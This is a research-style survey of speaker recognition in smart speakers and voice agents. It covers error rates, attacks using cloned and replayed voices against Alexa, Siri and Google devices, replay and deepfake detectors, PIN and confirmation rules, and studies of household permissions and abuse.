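The closest recent test is *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (Gautam, 2026), which studied software that talks to customers by phone and has to ignore televisions, relatives and colleagues in the background. Gautam took 400 real calls, used the first 15 seconds of each as enrolment, and inserted another real speaker at reduced volume into silences later in the call. For speech shorter than a second, the best of five models had an equal error rate of 28.7%.

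On live calls the lowest error rate was 30.6%, and the ranking of the models changed. ECAPA-TDNN's error rate rose from 29.8% in the constructed test to 51.3%, no better than guessing. Software that removes background noise mostly made speaker recognition worse, probably because it also removes details that distinguish one voice from another. Gautam therefore recommends using the cleaned sound for speech recognition and the original sound for speaker recognition.

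A smart speaker may do better than this. Most of the callers were men who spoke Hindi, so many of the voices were alike, and the phone network had degraded the sound. The system also judged each short remark separately, although combining several remarks from one caller should help. But the test does show that an error rate below 1% on VoxCeleb1 is a poor guide to performance on very short speech with other people in the background.

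Distance probably adds errors too. *FineSpeaker* also tested its model on working out who spoke when in a conversation, using half-second clips of speech. The error rate was 15.9% for a varied set of recordings and 35.5% for meetings recorded with a single distant microphone. The two sets differ in other ways, so distance may explain only part of the gap. Apple said in 2018, citing anecdotal evidence, that large, echoing rooms and noisy cars remained difficult.

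### Picking a resident or rejecting a stranger

*Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (2022) points out that a shared smart speaker has to tell the members of a household apart and also ignore people from outside it. A personal phone can treat these two tasks as one.

The device can pick a resident by choosing the profile with the highest score. Suppose a visitor scores 0.28 against the father's profile, 0.31 against the mother's and 0.42 against the daughter's. A device that only picks the best match would mistake the visitor for the daughter. If it also required a score of at least 0.60, it would treat the visitor as unknown.

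Chen and colleagues tested the first task on simulated four-person households built from VoxCeleb1, with two enrolment recordings for each person. The usual method picked the wrong person 3.1% of the time when household members were chosen at random, and 7.9% when the researchers chose people with similar voices. The rate was 4.7% for all-male households and 5.4% for all-female ones.

The researchers then used 320 more recordings from each household, without labels showing who was speaking, to adjust the scores for how similar the voices in that household were. For similar voices, this reduced the errors from 7.9% to 2.4%. Adding pictures of the speakers' faces reduced them to 0.5%, though that requires a camera. An earlier Amazon study, *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2021), also adapted the scoring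 to each household and cut the equal error rate on real internal data by 49.2%.

All the test speech in Chen and colleagues' experiment came from members of the household, so the experiment did not test how the system handles strangers. Picking the right person also becomes harder as the group grows. In *Multimodal Speaker Identification in Classroom Environments* (2026), the system's first choice was correct for only 41 to 55% of remarks shorter than three seconds, although the right pupil was among its top five choices for 72 to 82%.

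Each extra voice profile on a device gives a stranger another chance to match one. A Google speaker can hold up to six. If a stranger had a 3% chance of matching each of the six, and the chances were independent, they would have about a 17% chance of matching at least one. Google warns that a person who sounds like the owner may be able to see the owner's calendar or send an email.

The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Homebot* (2026), an experimental home assistant, uses the cosine score as a lightweight signal of which family member is speaking, so that it can apply that person's preferences. A wrong guess might make it play the wrong playlist. Gautam recommends a stricter threshold for his phone agents, because a stranger's remark can derail the conversation, while a wrongly rejected caller can repeat the sentence.

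### The wake word or the whole request

Apple's researchers found significant improvements when they checked the voice throughout the request instead of only in "Hey Siri". ReDimNet's error rate on VoxCeleb1 fell from 4.2% with one second of speech to 1.6% with two, which suggests how much the extra speech can help.

A device has to decide whether to wake before it hears the whole request. It could check the speaker's voice quickly on the wake word, then more strictly on the full request before acting. A short request such as "Alexa, stop" would still provide little speech for the second check.

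Checking a whole request at once can also miss a change of speaker. If the owner says "Hey Siri" and a child adds "call Grandma", a single vector for the sentence mixes the two voices and may still score high enough to pass. *FineSpeaker* tries to avoid this mixing by giving each short stretch of speech its own vector, based mostly on the sound close to it. Its equal error rate on VoxCeleb1 was 4.7% for stretches of about 40 milliseconds, compared with 18.1% for the best of the older networks on two of its own frames. That might be accurate enough to catch some changes of speaker within a request, although *FineSpeaker* did not test the method on commands to a device.

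## Recorded and cloned voices

A speaker vector describes how a voice sounds, but not whether the sound came from a person or a loudspeaker. A good recording of the owner can therefore match the voice profile about as well as the owner does. A cloned voice, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, can also match closely enough to pass. Even when the device correctly identifies the owner's voice, the command may come from someone else.

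### Replay, synthesis and conversion

In a replay attack, someone records the owner and plays the recording to the device. The voice is real, but the attacker can use only words that the owner has said. Speech synthesis removes this limit because a program learns the owner's voice from samples and then speaks any sentence the attacker types. In voice conversion, the attacker says the sentence and the program changes the voice to the owner's while keeping the words.

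An attacker may need very few words, because many devices check only the voice that says the wake word. In the 2017 DolphinAttack study, Zhang and colleagues pieced together "Hey Siri" from other speech, taking "Hey" from "he" and "cake" and "Siri" from "city" and "carry", and the result woke an iPhone 4s. They used a clean synthetic voice, however, and scraps of real conversation would be harder to join.

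They also considered an attacker who has no sample of the owner's voice, such as someone with a stolen phone. They enrolled one of Google's synthetic voices on Siri, then played "Hey Siri" in 89 other ready-made voices from nine speech programs. Siri accepted 35 of these voices (39%), although none imitated the enrolled voice.

The 39% acceptance rate in the 2017 test is far above the 3 to 12% that Apple measured for human imposters. But the enrolled voice and the imposter voices were all synthetic, and such voices may resemble each other more than human voices do. Results also varied by the program that generated the voice, with nine of 22 voices from one program passing but only one of 13 from another. The test used only one enrolled voice on one phone, so the 39% is a poor estimate of the risk to a human owner. It does show that an attacker who can keep trying voices may not need to clone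 the owner's.

### Cloned speech against Alexa in 2021

*Hello, It's Me* (Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues, 2021) tested clones of real people's voices. Fourteen volunteers set up Alexa voice profiles and recorded 20 sentences each. The researchers used SV2TTS, a free synthesis program that can work from five seconds of speech, to produce seven commands in each person's voice. The volunteers then played the commands through a loudspeaker about 15 cm from a phone running Alexa.

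In 61 of 98 trials (62%), Alexa responded as it did to the real voice. At least two commands worked for every volunteer, and successful commands included requests to check email and donate to charity.

Some of these successes may have had little to do with the cloning. In a few extra trials, Alexa gave private data to a different person. Asking Alexa who was speaking, the most direct test of identity, worked for only five of the 14 volunteers, while asking for the week's calendar worked for 12. The 62% figure therefore probably overstates how often Alexa mistook the cloned voice for the owner's.

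The same team ran a larger test on Microsoft's Azure speaker recognition service. SV2TTS's average success rate varied with the set of speakers but never exceeded 30%. For 62.5% of the speakers, however, at least one phrase out of ten got through, so an attacker who is allowed repeated attempts has a much better chance of success than the average for a single attempt. An older synthesis program, which had fooled older speaker recognition more than 90% of the time, succeeded at most 11% of the time on Azure.

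### Current cloning programs

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese bank WeBank, repeated the test with newer software in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They set the threshold of a speaker-recognition network, ECAPA-TDNN, so that only about one stranger in 10,000 should pass. It still accepted 43% of the clones from the voice-conversion program, and 56% and 83% of those from the two synthesis programs.

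A threshold high enough to exclude most clones would often exclude the owner too, because the clones had average similarity scores of 0.56 to 0.68, while two genuine recordings of one person usually score between 0.6 and 0.8. The abstract refers to commercial systems, but ECAPA-TDNN is a research model, so these rates do not apply directly to any product.

The best recent evidence on products comes from *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants* (Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers enrolled one person on three smart speakers in a quiet living room and played a cloned wake word from within a metre. A different voice gave the rest of the command. The table shows whether each speaker accepted the clone as its owner, based on at least ten trials per combination.

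| Cloning program | Speech it learned from | Apple HomePod mini | Amazon Echo Show 5 | Google Home Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV2TTS | 13 seconds | No | Yes | No |
| Coqui XTTS v2 | 14 seconds | No | Yes | Yes |
| PlayHT | 90 seconds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resemble.AI | Set phrases read aloud | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Echo accepted even clones made with SV2TTS, the program from the 2021 study. The HomePod was the strictest. When it accepted a clone and the researchers asked who was speaking, it answered "you sound like" and the owner's name instead of "you are", which suggests a less certain match.

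Plain recordings of the owner also worked on the Echo and the Google speaker. The HomePod did not respond to them at normal speed but did at 1.2 or 1.5 times that speed. It never responded to ordinary synthetic voices, even when they only asked for music, so Apple may screen for artificial sound. The experiment covered one enrolled voice and one room, so results might differ for another owner.

### Listening for a loudspeaker

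Except in laser attacks, an attacker needs a loudspeaker to play a recorded or cloned voice, so a device that could detect the loudspeaker would not need to judge the voice. Meng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* that a loudspeaker pushes air with a vibrating diaphragm, while a person shapes it with the vocal tract, mouth and lips. The two produce different patterns of energy, especially between 20 and 300 hertz. With only one microphone, though, moving the device to another room can change the pattern as much as switching between a person and a loudspeaker.

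Two microphones can compare the sound field close to the source. One such method works when a person holds a phone near the face in a fixed position, but it works poorly beyond about 40 cm, so it is unsuitable for use across a room.

Meng and colleagues instead use the ring of microphones in a smart speaker. In their simplified model, the sound at microphone k is:

y_k = C s e^(−α d_k)

Here s is the sound at its source, d_k is the distance to the microphone, C is a constant and α is the rate at which air absorbs the sound, which depends on its frequencies. Taking logarithms gives log(C s) − α d_k. The first part is the same at every microphone, so the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread, depends only on the second:

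std(log y_1, …, log y_N) = α × std(d_1, …, d_N)

Suppose six microphones sit on a ring with a radius of 5 cm and someone speaks from two metres away. The standard deviation of the distances from the speaker to the microphones is about 3.5 cm, and it barely changes as the person walks around the room. With only two microphones, it would vary from 5 cm to zero, depending on the speaker's direction. The ring removes most of the effect of position and leaves α, which carries information about the source.

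The model ignores echoes and furniture, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula. Meng and colleagues combined this measure with other features and correctly classified 99.84% of their own recordings, which included speech played through 14 devices. On ReMASC, another team's collection of recordings, accuracy was 97.78%, compared with 84.37% for the best earlier method. If errors were equally common for real and played speech, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have about one wrongly rejected each month at 99.84% accuracy, and about three each week at 97.78%.

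It is hard to predict how well replay detection would work in a new home. According to *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025), ReMASC is the only collection with real replay recordings from several microphone arrays, and it covers four environments. A system that rejects speech from loudspeakers would also shut out someone who cannot speak and uses a speech synthesiser, unless the owner could make an exception.

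### Breath, questions and a second device

A microphone near the mouth can pick up breathing, which older synthetic speech often lacked. Hong and colleagues found that some of the newest programs produce natural breath sounds, so breathing is becoming a less reliable sign of a live speaker.

Asking the speaker to repeat a random phrase defeats old recordings, as does the random question suggested against lasers. The phrase has to change each time. The messaging app WeChat asked users to read out the same eight-digit number at every login, and Wenger and colleagues logged in to nine of 14 accounts with cloned speech. Even a new phrase is less effective against cloned speech than against recordings, because a synthesis program can say anything the attacker types. The device could set a short time limit for the reply, but a fast program might meet it. Owners would also have to respond to a challenge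 before each protected request.

A smart speaker can check a command against data from a second device, such as an accelerometer worn against the body that registers the vibrations of the wearer's speech. A cloned voice played across the room would not produce those vibrations. Meng and colleagues object that people have to carry the sensor. Other systems instead use ultrasound or radio waves to detect a person's movements, but they require extra equipment in the home.

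Apple already uses a simpler version. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues found that the HomePod gives priority to a nearby iPhone, watch or computer when identifying its owner, so they had to switch these off to test the voice check alone. The HomePod could send a text message only if the iPhone was within range, and if the voice did not match, the owner could use Face ID or a passcode. A passcode is much stronger evidence than proximity, since a phone can be nearby while its owner is asleep.

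### Detecting synthetic speech

Other detectors look for flaws that synthesis leaves in the sound. The main public test is ASVspoof, a series of research competitions. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth, which drew 54 participants. Contributors built cloning systems and tuned them to fool both speaker recognition and fake-speech detectors. The final test included 16 attacks that were absent from the training data, and it scored detectors on about 139,000 real recordings and 542,000 fake ones.

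The competition organisers' own speaker recognition system had an equal error rate of 5% when the imposters were real people, and much higher rates when the voices were fake. For a fake-speech detector, the equal error rate is the point where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real speech it rejects. The organisers' standard detector scored 29.12%, and the best entry, which could use outside training data, scored 2.59%. At that rate, a detector in a home with 20 commands a day would reject about one real command every two days.

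Those two scores appear in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for Neural Defend, which sells the detector they tested. The detector scored 0.14% on the same recordings, and they list four commercial rivals with scores below 1%.

A detector's error rate can vary widely between cloning methods. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an error rate of 3.60% overall, but 0.48% on XTTS and 7.74% on another program, YourTTS. A version of XTTS fooled both the Echo and the Google speaker in the living-room test, so a detector like this might have helped there, but an attacker who could choose the program would choose one that was harder to detect.

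### New programs and old loudspeakers

Accuracy falls much further when the fake comes from a program that the detector's training did not cover. It also falls when someone plays the fake aloud and a microphone records it again, as an attack on a smart speaker requires. ASVspoof 5 did not test this, but *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) did, with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Selvarajan and colleagues used recordings from *EchoFake* (2025), for which Zhang, Huang and Ren played real and cloned speech in a variety of rooms.

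| Detector tested by | Change in conditions | Equal error rate before | Equal error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Eight unfamiliar synthesis programs | 0.83% | 24.84% |
| Hong and colleagues | Added background noise | 0.83% | 16.24% |
| Müller and colleagues | Playback through a loudspeaker | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| Selvarajan and colleagues | Playback through a loudspeaker | 0.15% | 16.29% |

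Noise is the easiest of these problems to reduce. When Hong and colleagues added noise to the training recordings, the error rate in noise fell to 2.55%. Their test of unfamiliar programs used only 326 recordings, so the 24.84% error rate is a rough figure, but a larger study also found high error rates. Sharma and Wang's *VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight existing detectors on speech from ten recent programs. The best detector had an error rate of 28.98%, and several did no better than guessing. None had an error rate below 41% on speech from Seed-VC, a voice conversion program.

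Sharma and Wang used freely available detectors. Commercial ones appear to be well ahead, but Neural Defend's product also misses many fakes replayed through a loudspeaker. At its normal setting, it caught 99.84% of the original fakes but only 57.62% of the replayed ones. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who played three fake commands would have about an 81% chance of getting at least one past the detector, though that command would still have to match the owner's voice.

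The detector also passed 99.37% of the replayed recordings of real people. This is correct for a clone detector, since the speech is human, but a smart speaker would need to reject these recordings. A device therefore needs a way to tell whether a voice is coming from a loudspeaker, even if its detector can recognise every clone.

### Who could do this in a home

Many people have recordings of the owner. *ClearMask* (2025) lists phone calls, online meetings and posted recordings as sources, and notes that current programs can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Recording quality still matters. In tests by Wenger and colleagues, which used programs that are now old, even modest noise in the samples reduced the success rate to zero.

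A housemate can record the owner's wake word without the owner's cooperation. The owner may say "Alexa" in the kitchen every evening, and a phone on the counter can record it. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues think such recordings are difficult to get because public places are noisy, but a housemate doesn't need to record in public.

Far fewer people can play the sound near the device. Residents, guests and someone outside an open window can. A remote attacker would first have to take control of a television, phone or computer in the room. A broadcast reaches millions of rooms but can't imitate each owner's voice, so voice matching should protect better against advertisements than against a relative.

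An attacker also needs a good reason to clone a voice. A clone is unnecessary for playing music if the device does that for anyone. A thief has little reason to order goods, because Amazon sends them to the owner's registered address and the owner can return them. Private information is a better target, since a suspicious partner might want the owner's calendar or messages, and a burglar might want to know when the family will be away. Unlocking a door would be more valuable than either, if the lock accepted a voice match without a code.

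The most plausible attacker is someone who lives in or visits the home, and that person may have easier methods. When an unfamiliar voice asked an Echo who was speaking, Alexa offered to learn the voice, and researchers could then give commands with it. A criminal elsewhere would probably do better by using a cloned voice to call a relative or an employee. Wenger and colleagues cite a case in which fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice and ordered a subordinate to transfer money. The evidence for voice attacks on home assistants comes from tests on devices owned by researchers and volunteers.

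### What Google tells owners

GearBrain's *Google Home smart speaker* quotes a version of Google's warning about similar voices that lists making a payment among the risks. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, which covers Gemini for Home, presents voice matching as a way to get personal updates and the right music. It contains no warning about similar voices, recordings or clones.

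Google once let owners unlock Android phones by voice. According to PhoneArena's *Google Assistant on Android phones is getting slightly less convenient*, Google removed that option because a similar voice or a recording could unlock the phone. If the owner allows it, a matching voice can still get some personal results, such as calendar entries and shopping lists. Everything else that needs an unlocked phone requires a stronger method, such as a fingerprint or password.

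## What a known voice, a child or a stranger may order

Even a device that identified every voice correctly would need rules about what each person may order. Amazon does not treat a recognised voice as proof of identity, and tells developers in *Add Personalization to Your Alexa Skill* that "Personalization isn't authentication". Developers may use a recognised voice to pick somebody's bus route or exercise routine, but not when it is essential to know who is speaking.

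An unrecognised speaker sometimes has at least as much authority as a recognised one. In Amazon's example, John and Jane share an Alexa device registered to one Amazon account. John has linked his ride-hailing account to that Amazon account, and Jane has linked hers to her own voice profile. Every request Alexa sends to the ride-hailing skill carries a token for John's ride account. If Alexa recognises Jane, the request also carries a token for hers, and the skill should use that one. When their guest Mary asks for a ride, Alexa does not recognise her, so the skill receives only John's token and books the ride on his account.

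The same thing could happen to Jane if poor sound quality kept Alexa from recognising her. John may be happy to pay for either ride, but Mary can use his account because Alexa failed to identify her, not because he agreed. A developer can avoid this by having the skill refuse requests from unrecognised speakers or ask them for a code. The problem is wider in homes where nobody has enrolled. According to GearBrain's *Alexa Voice Profile features and security*, voice profiles are off by default, and while they are off Alexa responds to everyone as if they were the account holder.

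### Who may do what

The table combines Google's rules for music and personal information, as they stood in August 2026, with Amazon's rules for purchases and door locks. It applies when Google's voice recognition feature, Voice Match, is on and the Amazon account holder has limited purchases to recognised voices. Amazon updated its lock rule in September 2026 but does not date its customer pages on purchases.

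| Speaker | Music (Google) | Personal information (Google) | Purchases (Amazon) | Unlocking a door (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Own service | Own | Yes | With the spoken PIN |
| Enrolled adult | Own service, or another resident's | Own | If selected by the account holder | With the spoken PIN |
| Enrolled child | As for an enrolled adult, within parental controls | Not the adults' | Digital items only, unless selected | With the spoken PIN |
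| Guest | Service of the first person enrolled | None | Digital items only | With the spoken PIN |
| Any other unrecognised voice | Service of the first person enrolled | None | Digital items only | With the spoken PIN |

The device treats guests and strangers the same because it cannot tell them apart. It treats residents the same way when it fails to recognise them.

When a guest asks for a song, Google's speakers play it from the default music service of the first person who set up Voice Match. A YouTube video plays from that person's account. If the first person has not linked the service the guest asked for, the speaker tries the services of other residents. This affects the owner little, though Google has warned that other people's choices may change the owner's recommendations.

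Personal information has a stricter rule. According to Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays*, a device with Voice Match on gives out a person's calendar, email or photos only when it recognises that person's voice. Turning Voice Match off also turns off these personal results. The owner can then turn them back on without Voice Match, but then anyone can ask for them.

The voice check does not limit what the screen shows. With personal results on, a smart display shows upcoming calendar events, which anyone nearby can read or act on unless the owner changes a separate setting. Google also offers Guest Mode, which withholds personal results and deletes the guest's requests from the owner's account. But according to Google, anyone in the home, including a guest, can turn Guest Mode off by asking.

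An Amazon account holder can limit voice purchasing to "Only recognized voices" and select which people may buy. Amazon excludes digital purchases from this control, including Kindle books, Audible audiobooks, Prime videos, Alexa skills and Amazon Pay transactions. Anyone can still buy digital items, according to Make Tech Easier's *How to Avoid Accidental Voice Purchasing with Amazon Alexa*, so a guest who is blocked from ordering paper towels could still order a film. The film seems to need the control more, since the towels would take time to arrive and the owner could return them. An owner can instead turn off voice purchasing for everybody, as described in Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*.

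### A child asks for the orders

Amanda Caswell, a journalist, was using Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant based on a language model, when her ten-year-old son asked it to "Show recent orders". Alexa+ displayed the birthday presents she had bought him and began reading them out, including a football shirt he had wanted since June. She described this in *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid’s birthday* (Tom's Guide, undated, probably August 2025).

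The only failure was that Alexa+ did not check whether the boy should see his mother's orders. He spoke to the device in person and on purpose, and he did not pretend to be anyone else. The evidence is one parent's account, and she does not report trying the request again with voice profiles set up.

Caswell recommends hiding item titles in shopping notifications, setting up voice profiles and requiring a code for purchases. Hiding titles and requiring a code would probably not have helped, because her son asked for the list himself and bought nothing. Voice profiles might not have helped either. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists the features that change when Alexa recognises a voice, such as messages, calendars, reminders and purchasing limits, but not order history.

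Google always filters sensitive topics out of answers to enrolled children, according to its *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Guests also get filtered answers by default, but the owner can turn that filter off. A child the device does not recognise counts as a guest, so the default filter covers them too.

Suppose a young child asks 20 questions a day and the speaker fails to recognise the child's voice in one in ten. It then handles two questions a day under the rules for guests. The speaker filters those answers by default, but not if the parents have turned off the guest filter. The youngest children are the hardest to recognise, so the guest rules matter a great deal for them.

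Google advises homes with more than six members to first enrol those who need specific controls, such as children. Parents can decide whether people without a matched voice, including children and guests, may search the home's security camera history.

Amazon's option to limit purchases could have stopped an order like the Dallas girl's order for a dollhouse, as long as Alexa did not mistake her for a parent, but it would not have stopped her from buying a film.

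### The neighbour who called to Siri

In September 2016 a neighbour unlocked a man's front door by shouting to Siri from outside, according to the man's own account. The owner, Marcus, used an iPad Pro in his living room to control his smart home, including an August smart lock. MacDailyNews (2016) quotes a report by the journalist Tilley that Marcus was so pleased with the set-up that he invited his neighbour Mike to see it. One Friday morning Mike came to borrow some flour as Marcus was pulling out of the driveway. Mike said he would let himself in, ran to the door and shouted, "Hey Siri, unlock the front door," and it unlocked.

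Sophos News (2016) quotes Marcus's post about the incident, which matches Tilley's report. Both rely on Marcus's account, and neither describes an independent test. Mike was a friend and Marcus was watching, so this was not a break-in. But the method is plausible because the iPad had no passcode, so Siri could control the lock without anyone unlocking the iPad. Neither report explains why Siri responded to Mike's voice, though at the time voices other than the owner's sometimes activated it.

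Apple responded by recommending that all users set a passcode. Marcus objected that he was using the iPad as Apple had marketed it, and that walking over to enter a PIN would defeat the purpose. According to Digital Trends' *Siri may open smart locks for strangers*, he removed the lock, even though this meant he could no longer open the door remotely for his dog walker.

Five months later, August let customers unlock their doors through Alexa, but only with a spoken PIN. In the company's *First to Let Amazon Alexa Unlock My Door* (2017), its chief executive, Jason Johnson, said August first had to be sure it could maintain its security standard. Alexa still cannot unlock a door until the owner enables this in the app, according to Amazon's developer instructions of September 2026. During set-up, according to Consumer Reports, the owner re-enters the Amazon account's email address and password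 and creates a PIN, which must then be spoken every time.

Google Home also requires a PIN to unlock an August door, according to August's *Integrating with Google Home*. Google did not allow voice unlocking at all on the Nest lock it made with Yale. Apple's HomePod seems to require an unlocked iPhone. In *Using Siri to unlock doors* (2022), a HomePod owner asked why Siri told him to unlock his iPhone before it would open his basement door, even though it recognised his voice.

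Someone in Mike's position would now need the PIN or the owner's phone. Amazon also suggests turning off the microphones when nobody is home, but owners have to remember to do it each time they leave.

### A yes, a code or a phone

Besides a spoken yes, a confirmation step can require a code or a button press. In an example from Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills*, a woman asks for a ride to the Space Needle in Seattle. Alexa states the price and journey time and asks whether to book. When she says yes, Alexa asks for her profile PIN. She says it aloud, and the skill books the ride.

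By saying "yes", she confirms that Alexa has the right destination and that she accepts the price. This takes her a few seconds and works well against misheard requests but, as in the dollhouse case, it gives no evidence of who is speaking.

A PIN tests whether the speaker knows a secret. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so three random guesses have a 0.03% chance of success. Overhearing the PIN is much easier. The lock maker Kwikset reminds owners that they will be saying the code aloud, "or whispering quietly", so a guest in the next room may hear it, and a child may hear it every afternoon.

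A spoken PIN works for anyone who has learned it. Wyze, another lock maker, tells customers that anyone who says the PIN to a Google Home device can unlock the door. VentureBeat's *Why unlocking your door with Amazon's Alexa may never be completely safe* criticised Alexa's early door-lock feature for not also checking the speaker's voice. Schlage (2023) advises owners to change the PIN regularly, which limits how long an overheard PIN works, but the household has to remember each new one.

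A device can require both a recognised voice and a code, as in the ride-hailing example, or accept either one. Alexa can accept either for purchases. Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes a four-digit code that users can set for shopping. iDownloadBlog explains that once someone has given the code, Alexa stops asking for it when it recognises that person's voice, unless the owner turns this exception off.

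Suppose a teenager has a 3% chance of passing for a parent and a 50% chance of having overheard the code. Suppose too that the device fails to recognise the parent 5% of the time and the parent forgets the code 2% of the time. If these chances are independent, the two rules give very different results:

| Rule | Teenager succeeds | Parent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or code | 51.5% | 0.1% |
| Voice and code | 1.5% | 6.9% |

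Accepting either one makes shopping easy for the parent but gives the teenager two ways to place an order. Requiring both stops the teenager, but the device then refuses the parent about once in every 14 requests.

Amazon chose convenience for shopping. Strom, who worked on Alexa, told GeekWire in 2018 that a recognised customer could order without a PIN, and that Amazon would send a message so the customer could cancel a mistaken order. He also said that voiceprints were "not safe enough for large, important transactions". Amazon's rules for unlocking a car are stricter. Its *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles*, updated in July 2026, requires either a recognised voice and a PIN or one-time password, or a separate PIN managed by the carmaker. After three wrong attempts, the carmaker's PIN stops working until the owner resets it.

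Phone approval lets the owner authenticate a request without saying a secret aloud. Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini* says the HomePod may send a notification to the owner's iPhone to authenticate some requests. Someone who overhears the request gains nothing without the phone. But the owner has to find and unlock the phone, perhaps with wet hands or a child on one arm, when speaking is most useful.

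A device can also act first and notify the owner afterwards. The HomePod sends a notification to its owner's phone when it has carried out a request that uses personal information, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests*. This adds almost no inconvenience and suits a purchase that the owner can cancel. It is little help once a door has opened or Siri has read a message aloud.

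### Which residents should control what

*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 425 people in the United States about who should be allowed to use which functions of a smart home. Each participant was given one of 22 functions, such as playing music or seeing whether a door was locked, and said whether a spouse, a 16-year-old, an eight-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should each be allowed to use it always, sometimes or never.

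Participants wanted different rules for different functions of the same device. Averaged over the six kinds of people, 32.5% of answers were "never" for playing music on a voice assistant, compared with 59.7% for ordering goods. This supports setting permissions by function. Many products of the time set them by device instead, and *KRATOS* (2019), which proposes a more flexible system, notes that most platforms gave a user either full control or none.

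The person mattered even more than the function. The table shows how often participants chose "always", averaged over the functions they were asked about.

| Person | "Always" |
|---|---|
| Spouse | 93.5% |
| Visiting relative | 18.1% |
| Babysitter | 10.3% |
| Child of eight | 8.3% |
| Neighbour | 0.7% |

For online orders, 94.7% of respondents said the eight-year-old should never be allowed. Only 5.3% would always allow the teenager, but 73.7% would sometimes, often with supervision or limits on purchases. These percentages are rough because the 425 respondents were divided among 22 functions, or about 19 each. Even so, the near-unanimity about young children is hard to reconcile with Amazon's voice limit, which excludes digital purchases.

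He and colleagues also asked participants how bad a mistake would be. Among those who would never let the child order, 79% called a wrongly accepted order a major inconvenience. With locks, participants worried about being shut out, and 63.9% of those who wanted to give someone access to the lock's status called a wrong refusal a major inconvenience. One participant wrote about refusing a spouse, "I would not want my spouse to think I did not trust them."

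On average, 78.1% of participants said that age should matter, and 43.6% said that it should matter who else was nearby. But they disagreed about whether to allow more or less when the owner was nearby, so a manufacturer could not satisfy everyone with one default. Some would allow more because the owner could supervise, and others would allow less because the person could ask the owner instead.

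Weijia He and colleagues still found enough agreement to propose some defaults. Anyone at home could adjust the lights, only a spouse could buy things without conditions, and young children would need supervision. Participants were answering questions about imagined situations, and some had never used such devices.

### Controls that hardly anyone used

Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, built a phone app with the kind of controls that participants in He's survey had asked for. The app could limit each device by person or location, let a child use a device only when an adult was near, or send the owner a request for permission. Seven households in the Seattle area, with 19 active participants, used it for about a month.

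Most households tried the restrictions for a few days and then settled on the least restrictive settings. Only one group of roommates kept any restrictions, to stop each other from controlling the lights in their bedrooms, though none of them ever tried to. Participants said they trusted each other, or that a restriction would get in the way when someone had left a light on and wanted to turn it off from elsewhere.

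The effort of setup was another obstacle. One mother wanted her nanny to control the lights only while she was in the house, but never added her to the app because it was too much trouble. Zeng and Roesner let households set location limits for each person as well as each device, which multiplied the options. With three options per device, a home with 14 devices has 42 options, or 168 if four people each need their own settings.

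The Echo had unrestricted access to the connected devices, so a spoken command could bypass every limit in the app. One participant relied on this access to let her mother-in-law control the home without installing anything. The same participant wanted the Echo to tell voices apart, because her youngest son had no phone but could still give it commands.

The households volunteered for the study, and Zeng and Roesner excluded abusive relationships. Their results show that trust can replace technical controls in families and shared flats that already get on well, but provide little evidence about homes where people do not trust each other.

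### Disputes and control by one resident

Even friendly households have disputes over home devices. Zeng and Roesner cite earlier research on arguments about thermostat settings and about parents using front-door devices to monitor teenagers. In their own study, one member of a couple accidentally changed what the Echo was playing while away from the room or the house. Another participant gave her husband a child's permissions in the app after he caused confusion by connecting some devices more than once.

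A device that can identify speakers still needs a household rule for handling conflicting orders. If one resident asks for 18 degrees and another for 22, the device may recognise both correctly and have permission to obey both. The rule could be to follow the latest order, favour the account holder or keep to a range the residents had agreed.

The account holder can usually see and control more than others in the home. On Google's speakers, requests from an unrecognised voice may appear in the owner's account, where the owner can read them, although Google does not store the audio there. If a partner enrols their voice, Google stores their requests in the partner's own account instead. Alexa+ does not support switching between accounts, so Amazon lets each adult upgrade a separate account or lets the family register all its devices to one primary account, with a profile for each member. Using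 one primary account is simpler but gives one person control of more devices.

In an abusive relationship, that control can be dangerous. Zeng and Roesner cite research on abusers who harassed their victims by operating devices remotely and passed this off as the devices acting automatically. Better speaker recognition would not prevent this, because the system would correctly identify the abuser as the person in charge. Administrator controls that help parents restrict a child can also help an abuser stop a partner from controlling the heating or the locks.

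Too few restrictions can also help an abuser. *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2019), a review of security research, warns that poor authorisation lets members of a household spy on their partners. If the victim holds the account, the abuser only has to ask the speaker for the victim's messages or appointments. Voice matching might block such a request, but it would not stop an abuser who holds the account.

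Activity logs may help a victim prove that someone turned off the heating at night, but they also let whoever can read them follow a partner's movements. In the survey by He and colleagues, 76.8% of answers about deleting a lock's log were "never". Most participants seem to have thought of the log as protection against intruders, not as a record of themselves.

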